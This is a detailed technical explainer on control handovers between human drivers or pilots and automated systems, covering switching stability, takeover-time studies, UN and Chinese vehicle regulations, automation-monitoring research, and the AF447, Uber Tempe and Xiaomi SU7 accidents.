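Control engineers treat a handover as a switched system. The plant stays the same, but a switch σ selects whose command it receives:

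x(t+1) = f(x(t), u_σ(t), w(t)), with σ = h for the human or σ = m for the machine.

In the blending formula, this means α jumps between 0 and 1. The designer has to decide when the switch may change, who may change it, and what the plant does in the meantime.

### The stages of a handover

A handover from machine to human begins when the machine detects a condition it may soon be unable to handle, such as roadworks, heavy rain or a failing sensor. It then issues a takeover request. The driver, who may have been reading, looks up, works out what the traffic is doing and confirms that they are ready. The machine transfers control only after this confirmation. If the driver doesn't respond, it carries out a minimum risk manoeuvre.

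This table gives an invented example at 120 km/h, or 33.3 metres per second. (The other worked examples are invented too, unless they come from a named study.)

| Time since request | Distance covered | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | The car issues the request because of roadworks on its map |
| 1 s | 33 m | The driver looks up |
| 2.5 s | 83 m | The driver's hands are on the wheel |
| 5 s | 167 m | The driver has checked the mirrors and confirms |
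| 8 s | 267 m | The car has finished transferring the steering |
| 10 s | 333 m | If nobody has responded, the car starts to brake at 4 m/s² |
| 18.3 s | 472 m | If nobody has responded, the car has stopped |

The machine has to keep driving until the driver confirms the takeover, so it must issue the request while it can still drive safely. This is easy for roadworks marked on a map and harder for fog. If the machine doesn't detect that it has reached a limit, the driver gets no request.

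A touch of the wheel is not enough to confirm the handover, because a driver may grab the wheel for balance while reaching for a dropped phone. A system can also use a camera to check that the driver is looking at the road.

Handing control back to the machine takes less time than handing it to the driver, because a computer doesn't need to regain attention. But the machine must first check that it can operate in the current conditions, and the driver needs to know whether it has taken control. If the driver presses the button and lets go of the wheel without noticing that the machine has not taken over, nothing is controlling the car.

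### Who may start a handover, and who may refuse it

Drivers can usually take control whenever they want. *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), drawn up by the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe for cars that keep their lane by themselves, lets them do so at any time. But the steering input has to exceed a threshold, so that a knee against the wheel doesn't switch the system off, and the system may weaken an input that would cause an imminent collision.

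Drivers can hand over control only if the machine is able to take it, because it may be outside its operational design domain. The machine can request that the driver take over but can't force the driver to do so. If the driver is asleep, the lack of response has the same effect as a refusal. If the machine still switches off after a fixed time, nobody is in control of the vehicle, so the machine needs a minimum risk manoeuvre.

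The machine may also take control without requesting it, as an automatic emergency brake does. This is easier to justify when the danger leaves no time for a request, and the machine should return control once the danger has passed.

To prevent gaps, whoever has control should keep it until the other party has confirmed taking over. This rule does not work when the party in control can no longer drive. If the car's main camera fails at 120 km/h, ten more seconds of automated driving may be more dangerous than an immediate stop, so Regulation 157 lets the car begin the minimum risk manoeuvre at once after a severe failure.

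### How switching can destabilise the loop

Two controllers that each stabilise a car can make it unstable by taking turns. Let d be the car's distance from the lane centre in metres and v its sideways speed in metres per second, and let each turn last one second. The driver gets the car back to the centre quickly, but it arrives there with some sideways speed:

(d, v) → (0, −2d).

The machine removes the sideways speed, but the car drifts while it does so:

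(d, v) → (v, 0).

Acting alone, either the driver or the machine brings a car that starts 1 m right of the lane centre to rest at the centre within two turns. If they alternate, beginning with the driver, the car is 2 m to the left after two turns and 4 m to the right after four, because each leaves the car in a state that the other handles badly.

A badly chosen threshold can cause unintended handovers as often as every second. Suppose a machine hands control to the human when its confidence in the lane markings falls below 70% and takes it back when confidence rises above 70%. On a worn road where confidence fluctuates between 68% and 72%, control could change hands many times a minute.

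The remedy is hysteresis, which means using a different threshold for each direction. If the machine gives up control below 60% and offers to resume it only above 80%, small fluctuations no longer switch control back and forth.

A minimum time between switches also helps. In the example above, the error disappears if each party keeps control for at least two turns. More generally, suppose a switch can multiply the error by at most M, after which the error shrinks in proportion to e^(−λt). The error then falls from one switch to the next if the time T between them satisfies

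M·e^(−λT) < 1, or T > ln(M)/λ.

With M = 4 and λ = 0.5 per second, T must be more than 2.8 seconds. A designer would apply this limit only when the machine takes back control, because a driver who has to swerve can't wait 2.8 seconds.

### Abrupt and gradual transfer

A single switch can also disturb the plant. If the machine's command is 3 degrees of steering when the driver's is 0, the command jumps by 3 degrees at the transfer. Bumpless transfer avoids the jump by matching the new command to the old one. A computer taking over can do this easily by starting from the current steering angle, but matching is harder when a person takes over because no program can set the person's steering input.

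In a car with a mechanical steering column, the driver and the machine already share a wheel angle, but the machine's torque disappears when it disengages. Suppose the machine has been steering against a crosswind that would otherwise accelerate the car sideways at 0.3 m/s². If it disengages abruptly and the driver adds no force, the car is 15 cm off course after one second and 1.35 m after three. If α, the machine's share of control, instead falls steadily from 1 to 0 over three seconds, the car is less than 2 cm off course after one second and 45 cm after three. A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 85 cm on each side, so within those three seconds it leaves the lane after the abrupt transfer but not during the gradual one.

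The gradual transfer gives the driver time to feel the wind through the steering wheel and steer against it. Drivers need this time because people at first keep using the control behaviour that suited the plant they last controlled. In *Motor Learning Affects Car-to-Driver Handover in Automated Vehicles*, Russell, Harbott and others (2016) found that drivers on a test track needed time to adjust if the car's steering had changed since they last drove it.

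A gradual shift has its own dangers. A driver who grabs the wheel to avoid a pedestrian needs full authority immediately. If the machine is steering around the other side, blending the two commands at intermediate values of α can send the car into the pedestrian. The driver may also not know when the machine stopped helping. Gradual transfer is therefore better suited to a planned handover in a lane than to an override by the driver, which calls for immediate transfer.

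### The time budget

At 120 km/h, a car covers 100 m in 3 seconds and 333 m in 10. A time budget of 10 seconds therefore requires the car's sensors and maps to identify the limit at least 333 m ahead. If the car must be able to stop before the limit when nobody responds, it needs another 139 m to brake at 4 m/s², or 472 m in all. At 60 km/h, the total is about 200 m.

At 120 km/h, a car whose sensor detects an obstacle 150 m ahead has 4.5 seconds before it reaches the obstacle. Braking at 6 m/s² stops the car in 93 m, so it can avoid the obstacle if it starts braking within about 1.7 seconds. Waiting for a driver to look up could take that long. Handovers can deal with limits that the machine can predict, but the machine has to handle sudden obstacles itself.

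The average takeover time is a poor guide to the time budget. Suppose half of all drivers take over within 2.5 seconds, and the times have a long tail of slow responses (a log-normal distribution with a spread of 0.5). A budget of 5 seconds is then too short in about 8% of cases, and one of 10 seconds in about 0.3%. Even with the 10-second budget, the car would have to stop by itself in roughly 2,800 of every million handovers.

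### How long drivers take

The largest body of evidence on takeover time is *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and others, 2019), a meta-analysis of 520 average times from 129 studies. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72. Studies with longer averages tended to have more variation between drivers.

Drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment, and when the request included a sound or a vibration. They took longer when they had been holding a device such as a phone or doing a visual task. Part of the delay with a handheld device is the time it takes to put it down before holding the wheel with both hands.

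The overall mean takeover time is hard to use because urgency affects it. Many experiments put an obstacle in the car's path and gave drivers a few seconds to react. Drivers who need longer than that crash or brake, so they don't add long takeover times to the data. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) instead asked 26 people in a simulator to take over at about 113 km/h with no hazard ahead. Their median time was 4.6 seconds when they had nothing else to do and 6.1 seconds when they had been reading, and the slowest response took almost 26 seconds. They may have been able to respond faster, but a time limit based only on emergencies would not give them the time they chose to take.

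The evidence is less clear on how much a longer time budget improves the takeover itself. Gold, Damböck and others (2013) compared takeover requests made 5 and 7 seconds before an obstacle. Drivers with less time decided faster, but their takeovers were generally worse. A later meta-analysis of 51 experiments on conditionally automated driving (Weaver and DeLucia, 2022) found only weak evidence that shorter budgets impair performance. It found stronger evidence that distracting activities do, especially those that use the same resources as driving, such as the eyes. The forms of extra information that researchers had tried giving drivers during the takeover made no measurable difference.

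### From the first touch to full control

Most of these studies measure the time until the driver first touches the controls or makes a clear input. This time is easy to record, but a driver can turn the wheel in time and still steer badly.

In *Transition to Manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and others measured drivers' steering in a simulator after the automation switched off. In one condition it switched off at regular intervals, and in the other it switched off when the driver looked away from the road for too long. Drivers' eye movements were steadier in the regular condition, and their steering was also steadier after about 10 seconds. In both conditions, however, drivers took around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their position in the lane.

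At 120 km/h, a car covers between 1.2 and 1.3 km in that time. The time is much longer than Zhang's mean of 2.72 seconds because the two figures measure different things. An early touch may be enough to prevent a collision on a straight road, but a handover just before a narrow bend among roadworks requires the steering to have settled. A designer who needs settled steering could issue the request much earlier or let the machine keep assisting for half a minute after the transfer.

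Why some drivers never respond at all, and what accidents have resulted, is a question about attention during the long period before the request.

### Handing over before the margin is gone

Conventional autopilots often disengage when they can no longer control the aircraft, which can return control to the pilot at the worst possible moment. *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots*, by Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy, bases the handover on what the aircraft still has in reserve. They call this the capacity for maneuver. For one control surface, it is

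c = 1 − |u|/u_max,

where u is the current command and u_max the largest one the surface can follow. If an elevator can move 20 degrees and the autopilot is using 5, the reserve is 75%. If damage forces the autopilot to use 18 degrees, only 10% is left. A pilot who takes over at 20 degrees has nothing left to push with in that direction.

The rule does not wait for the reserve to reach a fixed minimum. It compares how fast the reserve is changing with how fast it changes in normal flight:

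F = (rate of change − usual mean) / (3 × usual standard deviation).

The pilot takes over when a smoothed version of F reaches 1 or −1. In one setting the usual mean was 0.028 and the standard deviation 0.038, and the trigger points were three standard deviations either side of the mean, at −0.086 and 0.142. The rule can therefore trigger a handover while most of the reserve remains. It can also trigger one when the reserve grows unusually fast, which may be harmless or may show that the autopilot has stopped using its controls effectively.

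Eraslan and colleagues tested the timing of the handover in a desktop simulation. Participants watched an autopilot follow a moving line. The aircraft's behaviour then changed suddenly, and participants took over with a joystick when they heard a sound. The sound came immediately after the change, at the moment given by the reserve rule, or late. Fifteen people, one of them a pilot, experienced a harsh change, and three people a mild one. The last column for each change shows how much the tracking error rose from the 10 seconds before the change to the 10 seconds after it, in the study's own units.

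| Sound | Harsh: delay | Harsh: error | Harsh: rise | Mild: delay | Mild: error | Mild: rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, autopilot alone | – | 478 | – | – | 408 | – |
| Immediate | 0 s | 354 | 82 | 0 s | 236 | 209 |
| Reserve rule | 1.1 s | 348 | 26 | 6.2 s | 217 | 203 |
| Late | 5.5 s | 383 | 216 | 10 s | 259 | 196 |

After the harsh change, handing over according to the rule reduced the tracking error by 27% compared with the autopilot alone, to about the same level as with an immediate sound. This is a good result for the rule because it only requires monitoring the controls, while an immediate sound requires detecting the failure as soon as it happens.

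The rise in error is a less clear measure of how smooth the transfer was. Participants needed about a second to react, so after a late sound in the mild case they took control 11 seconds after the change. The 10-second window had already closed, so the value of 196 measures only the autopilot's error. In the harsh case, the late group spent most of the window without control. Starting the window at the transfer would give a better comparison.

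The autopilot also had fixed settings designed for the undamaged aircraft, so it was a weak baseline. Participants responded to a sound that the experimenters had timed in advance from simulations, so the experiment tested when to alert pilots but not whether they can judge the reserve themselves.

A second experiment avoided the handover by not letting participants steer. Ten people supervised an autopilot that adapted to damage in a simulated F-16 fighter, while two failures reduced the effect of the aircraft's controls to 20% and then to 15%. They set a number from 1 to 20 that determined how strongly the autopilot held back its use of the controls. Holding back more kept more control in reserve but made the aircraft follow commands less closely. With the participants' settings, the average reserve was 1.16 times the desired level, compared with 0.81 to 0.92 times for three autopilots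 without human help.

The experimenters had taught participants the best setting for each single failure, and participants had to find one for the combination. In the best-performing version, the autopilot also received an estimate of how severe the damage was. The paper describes this estimate as information from an alert pilot, but the computer supplied it, with a fixed error. The experiment therefore suggests that a person can help an autopilot handle failures without taking over, but it does not show that pilots can estimate damage well enough to get the full benefit.

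### Authority, ability, responsibility and control

A handover can change who has authority and responsibility as well as who steers. *Towards a Dynamic Balance Between Humans and Automation* (Flemisch, Heesen and others, 2012) distinguishes four things that each party can have: the ability to perform a task, the authority to perform it, actual control, and responsibility for the outcome. The paper argues that these should be consistent: neither party should have authority over a task it cannot perform, or bear responsibility for something it has neither the authority nor the ability to control.

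Ability, authority, control and responsibility can change at different speeds during a handover. Suppose a driver touches the wheel after three seconds and the machine stops steering. Authority and control pass to the driver at that moment, and perhaps legal responsibility too. If the driver's steering takes another half a minute to stabilise, ability lags behind the other three. The condition suggests that the driver should regain ability first, then receive authority and control, and become responsible last.

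The condition can also fail in the other direction in aircraft and cars. The 737 MAX crews had the responsibility and authority to stop MCAS but lacked the knowledge to do so.

Flemisch and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the levels of driving automation. They describe an "unsafe valley" between Level 2 and Level 3, where a car drives well enough for its driver to stop paying attention but still requires that attention. The driver remains responsible but becomes less able to intervene.

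The condition is useful for checking a design, but the designer still has to choose a measure of sufficient ability, such as two seconds of steady gaze or thirty seconds of steady steering. The condition also can't always be met, because when a machine fails suddenly, the driver may have to act before regaining full ability or leave the car with no controller.

### What vehicle regulations require in late 2026

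The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic required every driver to be able at all times "to control his vehicle or to guide his animals". Flemisch and colleagues recount that the mention of animals allowed lawyers to argue that control could include more than direct steering, since a rider guides a horse without determining each of its steps. Later rules describe in much more detail what a driver may leave to the car.

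**Automated lane keeping.** Regulation 157 was the first UN regulation to let drivers stop watching the road. The original version took effect on 22 January 2021 and covered speeds up to 60 km/h, according to *UN R157* in the GlobalAutoRegs database of vehicle regulations. Mercedes received the first approval under the regulation in December 2021. A later series of amendments raised the limit to 130 km/h and added provisions for lane changes, and UNECE's amended *UN Regulation No. 157* entered into force on 4 January 2023.

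For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the car must issue its takeover request (a "transition demand" in the regulation) early enough to stop before the event if the driver does nothing. For an unplanned event, it must issue the request as soon as it detects the problem. The car must intensify the warning within 4 seconds. If the driver is using an in-car display for something other than driving, UNECE requires the car to suspend that activity as soon as the request begins.

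The car continues to drive in the meantime. Except after a severe failure, it may begin the minimum risk manoeuvre no earlier than 10 seconds after the request. During the manoeuvre, it should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s². Taking the wheel ends the request only if the driver is also attentive, which the car can judge from the direction of their gaze or head. The car must also check throughout the trip that the driver is available, based on at least two signs from the last 30 seconds, such as blinking or deliberate movements.

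Ten seconds is several times the average takeover time in Zhang's meta-analysis, so most drivers should be able to respond. But it is much less than the 35 to 40 seconds that drivers needed to steer steadily in the study by Merat and others. The regulation protects against drivers who don't respond, but less against those who respond in time and then steer poorly.

**Driver assistance.** UN Regulation 171 covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver remains in charge. Highways News' *Autonomous car rules advancing faster than the vehicles themselves, says the UN* reported its adoption in early 2024 and its planned entry into force that September. These systems make no takeover request in the Level 3 sense, because the driver remains responsible throughout. The car monitors whether the driver is engaged and issues increasingly strong warnings if not. If the driver still doesn't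 respond, the car must come to a controlled stop.

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, objects in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* to later rules that let drivers take their hands off the wheel. Its specialist Frank Mütze points out that the driver remains fully responsible but may have to intervene in a split second after a long period of monitoring. Flemisch and colleagues warn about this inconsistency. A camera that checks the driver's eyes reduces it, but a driver can look at the road without taking in what is there.

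**Automated driving systems.** In June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted global rules for automated driving from Level 3 upwards, in two texts with the same technical basis. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the UN Regulation is binding on countries that apply it, including Japan and the EU countries. The Global Technical Regulation is a template that countries such as the United States, China and Canada have to turn into their own rules. GlobalAutoRegs lists the UN Regulation as No. 185.

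Reports differ on when the rules take effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that they were expected to take effect within about a month, while an official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* gave January 2027. They may refer to different texts, since Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives the period of roughly one month for the Global Technical Regulation. That regulation creates no enforceable duties until a country has made its own rules.

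The new rules rely less on fixed tests than on a safety case, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful driver. They distinguish features that need a fallback user, a person who must resume control on request, from features that don't. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the security company AUTOCRYPT, the car must verify that the fallback user is ready before it transfers control. If that person is missing or doesn't respond, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition".

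How a car should recognise readiness was still under discussion shortly before adoption. A proposal from April 2026, recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), divided the area a user might need to look at into zones: the windscreen, side windows, three mirrors and instruments. Depending on the situation, the user might have to look at one zone or several. For example, a driver about to brake behind a queue mostly needs to look through the windscreen, but one about to change lanes also needs to check a mirror.

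Inside Global Tech mentions disabling the manual controls while the system drives as a possible safeguard against misuse. This would prevent an accidental takeover by a child or a sleeping passenger, but it would also let the system block a deliberate takeover, a power that Regulation 157 mostly reserves for imminent collisions.

The Chinese government issued two mandatory standards in the summer of 2026, and neither is in force yet. GB 47955-2026 applies to driver assistance from 1 January 2027. According to Caixin's *China Sets Safety Requirements for Assisted Driving* (2026), it covers basic single-lane, basic multi-lane and navigation-assisted systems, and its subjects include user training and the interaction between driver and car. Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles* puts the share of new Chinese passenger cars with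 such assistance at 70% in 2026, so the rules will affect most buyers.

China's GB 44721-2026 applies to Levels 3 and 4 and takes effect on 1 July 2027 for new vehicle types and a year later for all types. According to GlobalAutoRegs, if the fallback user of a Level 3 car fails to take over, the car must perform a minimum risk manoeuvre and be able to change lanes during it. It can then leave a fast lane before stopping, which is safer than stopping in one, but only if its sensors can still detect traffic behind it. China's representative told a UN working party in January 2026 that the national rule builds on the draft Global Technical Regulation and adds more detailed provisions (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

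## Why operators fail to take over: monitoring studies and accidents

Rules for automated cars have to provide for drivers who respond badly to a takeover request or don't respond at all. The classic explanation of why people fail at this predates such cars and comes from process plants, where operators monitor automated equipment. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) pointed out that designers often automate a plant because they consider its operator unreliable, then leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator has to watch the machine and take over when something unusual happens.

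As the machine works better, the operator has to act less often, and so gets less practice and has less reason to pay attention. The few cases that remain are the ones the machine could not handle. A person who takes over from a failing plant should therefore be more skilled than average, but is likely to be less skilled.

Better automation can make a system safer even when its operator misses more of the failures. Accidents happen at a rate of f·m, where f is the number of machine failures per hour and m is the proportion that the operator misses. Suppose that a machine fails once in 100 hours and its operator misses 10% of the failures, which gives one accident in 1,000 hours. (The numbers in the worked examples are again invented.) A better machine fails once in 10,000 hours, and its bored operator misses 60% of the failures, which gives one accident in about 16,700 hours. The system is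 much safer, although the operator is six times as likely to miss a failure. But an engineer who still assumes that the operator misses only 10% will expect one accident in 100,000 hours.

### Attention, awareness, skill and trust

Operators can fail to take over for several reasons, which call for different remedies. One is a loss of vigilance, the ability to keep noticing rare signals. According to experiments by Mackworth (1950), cited by Bainbridge, even highly motivated people cannot keep watching an almost unchanging display for more than about half an hour. Making operators write down the readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

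Situation awareness, which means knowing what the system is doing and what it is likely to do next, takes time to build. Bainbridge notes that operators of manual plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Automation can also hide information operators need, because feedback corrects an error without identifying its cause. If a tyre slowly loses air, a lane-keeping system steers against the pull and keeps the car centred, so the driver may not learn of the problem until the system can no longer compensate.

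Operators lose skill without practice, particularly skill at judging the gain and timing of corrections, on which the stability of the loop depends. An expert who has only monitored the plant for years may therefore make it oscillate, and then find it hard to tell whether the fault or their own corrections are the cause.

Excess trust means relying on a machine in situations it can't handle. It can make people look away, but it can also keep people who are watching from acting. A driver may see an obstacle in time to brake but wait for the car to do it.

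### Experiments on monitoring

Linda Onnasch and others (2014) tested Bainbridge's argument in a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A machine that only gathers and analyses information has a lower degree of automation than one that also chooses actions. For each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by result, then calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings that runs from −1 to 1.

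| What they compared with the degree of automation | Average tau | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the machine worked | 0.51 | 16 |
| Performance after it broke down | −0.34 | 9 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 | 11 |
| Workload as participants felt it | −0.24 | 12 |

More automation went with better results in normal operation and worse results after a breakdown. The contrast was sharpest when the machine moved from analysing information to choosing the action. In experiments that included this shift, tau was 0.68 in normal operation and −0.90 after a breakdown, although the second value seems to come from only two experiments.

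A tau shows the direction of an effect but not its size, so these results cannot predict how much worse an operator will perform. Most participants were students, and only three of the experiments used experts in realistic simulations. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces, because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones.

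Volvo's test-track study, *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), used a more realistic setting. In three experiments, 106 people supervised a car that drove very reliably for 30 minutes. The vehicle ahead then left the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, which the test car did not avoid. The researchers had told drivers about the system's limits and their duty to supervise it. The car also reminded them if they stopped paying attention, which kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it.

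With 76 drivers, the true crash rate could plausibly be from 19% to 39%. People may also trust a car on a researcher's test track more than they would trust their own in traffic. Still, the result distinguishes failing to see a hazard from failing to understand that one has to act, because the drivers who crashed had seen the obstacle. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, found that only drivers who reported high trust in the system crashed, and that requiring drivers to hold the wheel did not make them respond earlier.

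*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study of current hands-off driver assistance, found a similar pattern. Most drivers acted ahead of the hazard when driving manually. With the assistance, drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later than in manual driving and came closer to a collision. The study found no consistent evidence that they were slower to first look at the hazards.

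Research on where drivers look is less consistent. Vasta and Biondi (2025) conducted a meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, because earlier results conflicted. Some studies, for example, had found that drivers glanced away from the road much more, and others had not. What drivers do with their spare attention may explain part of this. An earlier review, *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), found that automation reduced situation awareness when drivers turned to other tasks, but could improve it when they were motivated or told to watch their surroundings.

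### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 crashed into the Atlantic on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. According to the 2012 final report by the BEA, France's accident investigation bureau, the captain was resting and two co-pilots were flying when ice crystals blocked the sensors that measure airspeed.

| Seconds after the autopilot disconnected | Aircraft | Crew |
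|---|---|---|
| 0 | Speed readings disagree; the autopilot disconnects and the protection against stalling is lost | One co-pilot takes the stick and soon raises the nose |
| 11 | Speed readings are still wrong | The other co-pilot remarks that they have lost the speeds |
| 31 | The left display shows the right speed again | The aircraft has climbed and slowed down |
| 46 | A continuous stall warning begins | The co-pilot selects full thrust and keeps raising the nose |
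| 100 | The stall warning stops, although the aircraft is still stalled | The captain has just returned |
| 263 | The aircraft hits the sea | |

The computers had detected that the speed readings were inconsistent, but the BEA found that no display clearly showed this to the crew, who had to work it out from a series of other messages. The aircraft itself was sound and could have continued if the co-pilots had kept its attitude and thrust roughly as they were. The speed readings recovered within about a minute.

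The stall warning then gave them misleading feedback. Below a measured speed of 60 knots, the computers rejected the angle-of-attack readings and the warning stopped. When the co-pilot later lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the measured speed rose and the warning started again.

The co-pilot took over within a second or two, so loss of vigilance does not explain this accident. The crew lacked situation awareness, and probably skill. The co-pilot's first sideways movements took the stick almost from one stop to the other, a very high gain at cruising height. According to the BEA, neither co-pilot had trained for manual flying or unreliable speed readings at high altitude. The failure also switched off the Airbus's hard limit against stalling just when the crew had to fly by hand.

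### The Uber test car in Tempe

An Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018. The following table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), with approximate distances calculated from the recorded speeds.

| Seconds before impact | Distance left | Machine | Operator |
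|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 108 m | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down towards her phone |
| 2.6 | 50 m | Classifies her as a bicycle that is not in the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | 28 m | Detects an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer around it | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | 22 m | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second, without an alert | Looks up about 0.2 s later |
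| 0.2 | 4 m | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gently | Receives her first warning |
| 0.02 | Under 1 m | Gives up control | Steers left at 63 km/h |

The machine detected the woman in time but never correctly predicted her path. Its software did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It also discarded an object's previous positions whenever it reclassified the object, and it reclassified her several times. After each change, it had no record of her movement and treated her as stationary or moving along the next lane.

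Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s². At that rate, a car travelling at 71 km/h needs about 28 m to stop, so the system could have avoided the collision if it had started braking by roughly 1.5 seconds before impact. When it detected the emergency, it delayed braking for one second because Uber worried that false alarms would cause violent braking. It still did not brake hard after the delay, because the design allowed hard braking only when that could prevent the collision entirely. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while the test system was driving.

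All this left the operator as the main protection in an emergency. She had spent 34% of the driving time looking towards the bottom of the centre console, once for 26.5 seconds. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one, according to Fortune (2019).

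About 19 minutes before the crash, the system alerted the operator that it was disengaging, and she took over within 3 seconds. If it had alerted her when it first detected the woman, the same reaction time would have left her 2.6 seconds and about 50 m, enough to stop. But if a car sounded an alert for every object it could not identify, its operator would soon learn to ignore alerts.

### The Xiaomi SU7 crash

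Three university students died on 29 March 2025 when a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Anhui province, where roadworks had diverted traffic into the opposite lane. Shen reported for the news site Jiemian that the authorities in Tongling had set up an investigation team, but no official report seems to be public. Accident reports in China usually aren't, according to Hindustan Times' *Locked doors trapped driver in fatal 2025 Xiaomi Corp crash*. The timeline below therefore relies entirely on data that Xiaomi released, which Zhu sets out in *Xiaomi SU7 electric vehicle crash in Anhui leaves 3 dead*.

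| Time from the obstacle warning | Event, according to Xiaomi |
|---|---|
| −1,027 s | Navigation-assisted driving begins; speed 116 km/h |
| −967 s | The car issues a mild distraction alert |
| −456 s | The car tells the driver to hold the wheel |
| 0 s | The car warns of an obstacle and starts to slow down |
| 1 s | The driver takes control, steers left and presses the brake pedal to 31% |
| 2 s | The driver steers slightly right, with the pedal at 38% |
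| 2 to 4 s | The car hits the barrier at about 97 km/h |

On these figures, the driver reacted quickly, taking control about a second after the warning, but the car still had 70% of its original kinetic energy when it hit the barrier. TechNode's *Five key facts about a dramatic Xiaomi EV crash that kills three* (2025) contrasts the few seconds she had with Chinese guidelines that suggest at least 10 seconds between a warning and the driver's takeover. At 116 km/h, the car would travel more than 320 m in that time.

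The car had no lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, and Xiaomi had not designed its emergency braking to react to barriers. If the car had braked at 8 m/s² from the moment of the warning, it would have needed about 65 m to stop. It would still have hit the barrier at roughly 35 km/h if the actual impact came two seconds after the warning, but would have stopped in time if the impact came four seconds after. The published times are not precise enough to tell which interval is correct.

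The released data also do not show where the driver was looking, how far away the car first detected the barrier, or how clearly signs marked the diversion. Xiaomi gave its logs to the authorities on 31 March (Xu, 2025, *Xiaomi's Stock Slides After Chinese Tech Giant Shares Initial Details*). The car's owner, whose fiancée was one of the victims, told a newspaper that he doubted the company's account.

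In September 2025, Xiaomi recalled 116,887 SU7s for a software update because their highway assistance might not recognise or respond properly to extreme situations, according to OECD's *Xiaomi Recalls Over 116,000 SU7 EVs* (2025). The recall shows a weakness in the system but does not establish that this weakness caused the crash in Anhui.

### Testing the remedies

The car in Tempe already carried a camera that recorded the operator's glances. A driver monitoring system that evaluated the images as she drove could have reacted to the 26.5-second glance more than 20 minutes before the crash. In the Volvo study, however, reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road without correcting their expectations. The Xiaomi driver had also received a distraction alert and a reminder to hold the wheel.

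Drivers can also satisfy a monitor without supervising the car. In interviews quoted in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, one driver admitted forgetting to nudge the wheel while listening to music or talking on the phone. Another had accidentally switched off Tesla's Autopilot while trying to prove that their hands were on the wheel. A better monitor might use behaviour over the whole trip. *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019) examined 54 drivers from the Volvo experiments and found that three patterns of behaviour before the obstacle appeared were related to crashing. If these patterns also hold for other drivers and roads, a car could use them to withdraw assistance early.

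Training improves operators' skill, and the BEA's findings on Air France 447 are good evidence that a lack of training matters. Bainbridge recommended letting operators control the plant by hand briefly each shift, or practise on a simulator. But no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so training has to teach general strategies as well as fixed responses. She found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends this criticism to the whole human factors profession, arguing that the profession suppresses human variability even though its remedies depend on people's ability to adapt.

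Telling people about a machine's limits is much cheaper than having them practise, but it did not prevent the crashes in the Volvo study. Letting them experience actual failures may work better. None of the 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis trained participants by exposing them to failures, so some of the harm it found from automation may be avoidable. Airlines can regularly train their pilots in simulators, but most car owners will never practise a takeover.

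A third approach is to keep the operator active through shared control. Onnasch and others recommend that people keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions where a return to manual control would be critical. This also preserves situation awareness, because a driver who is steering feels the wind and the road surface through the wheel. Operators sometimes want to stay involved themselves. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch it to manual.

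The Volvo results show that holding the wheel is not enough, so the driver's actions need to have a real effect on the car. This sacrifices some of automation's comfort and accuracy, and can cause the conflicts over a shared wheel described earlier. People can also let the machine do most of the work in shared control, as some users of the robot arm did. Some designers would instead have the person drive and the machine step in only when the driver is distracted. But drivers who learn to count on this help may look away more often.

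The last remedy is to remove the operator's duty to take over. Bainbridge favoured automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap. She thought failures that develop within seconds needed a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build the plant if this was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable. The Volvo study similarly concluded that automation should either not rely on the driver or make the need to act unmistakable. The Tempe crash supports this view, since the car had more than five seconds of sensor data. Fortune reported that Uber told the NTSB its revised software would have recognised the woman and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before impact, although this is the company's own estimate.

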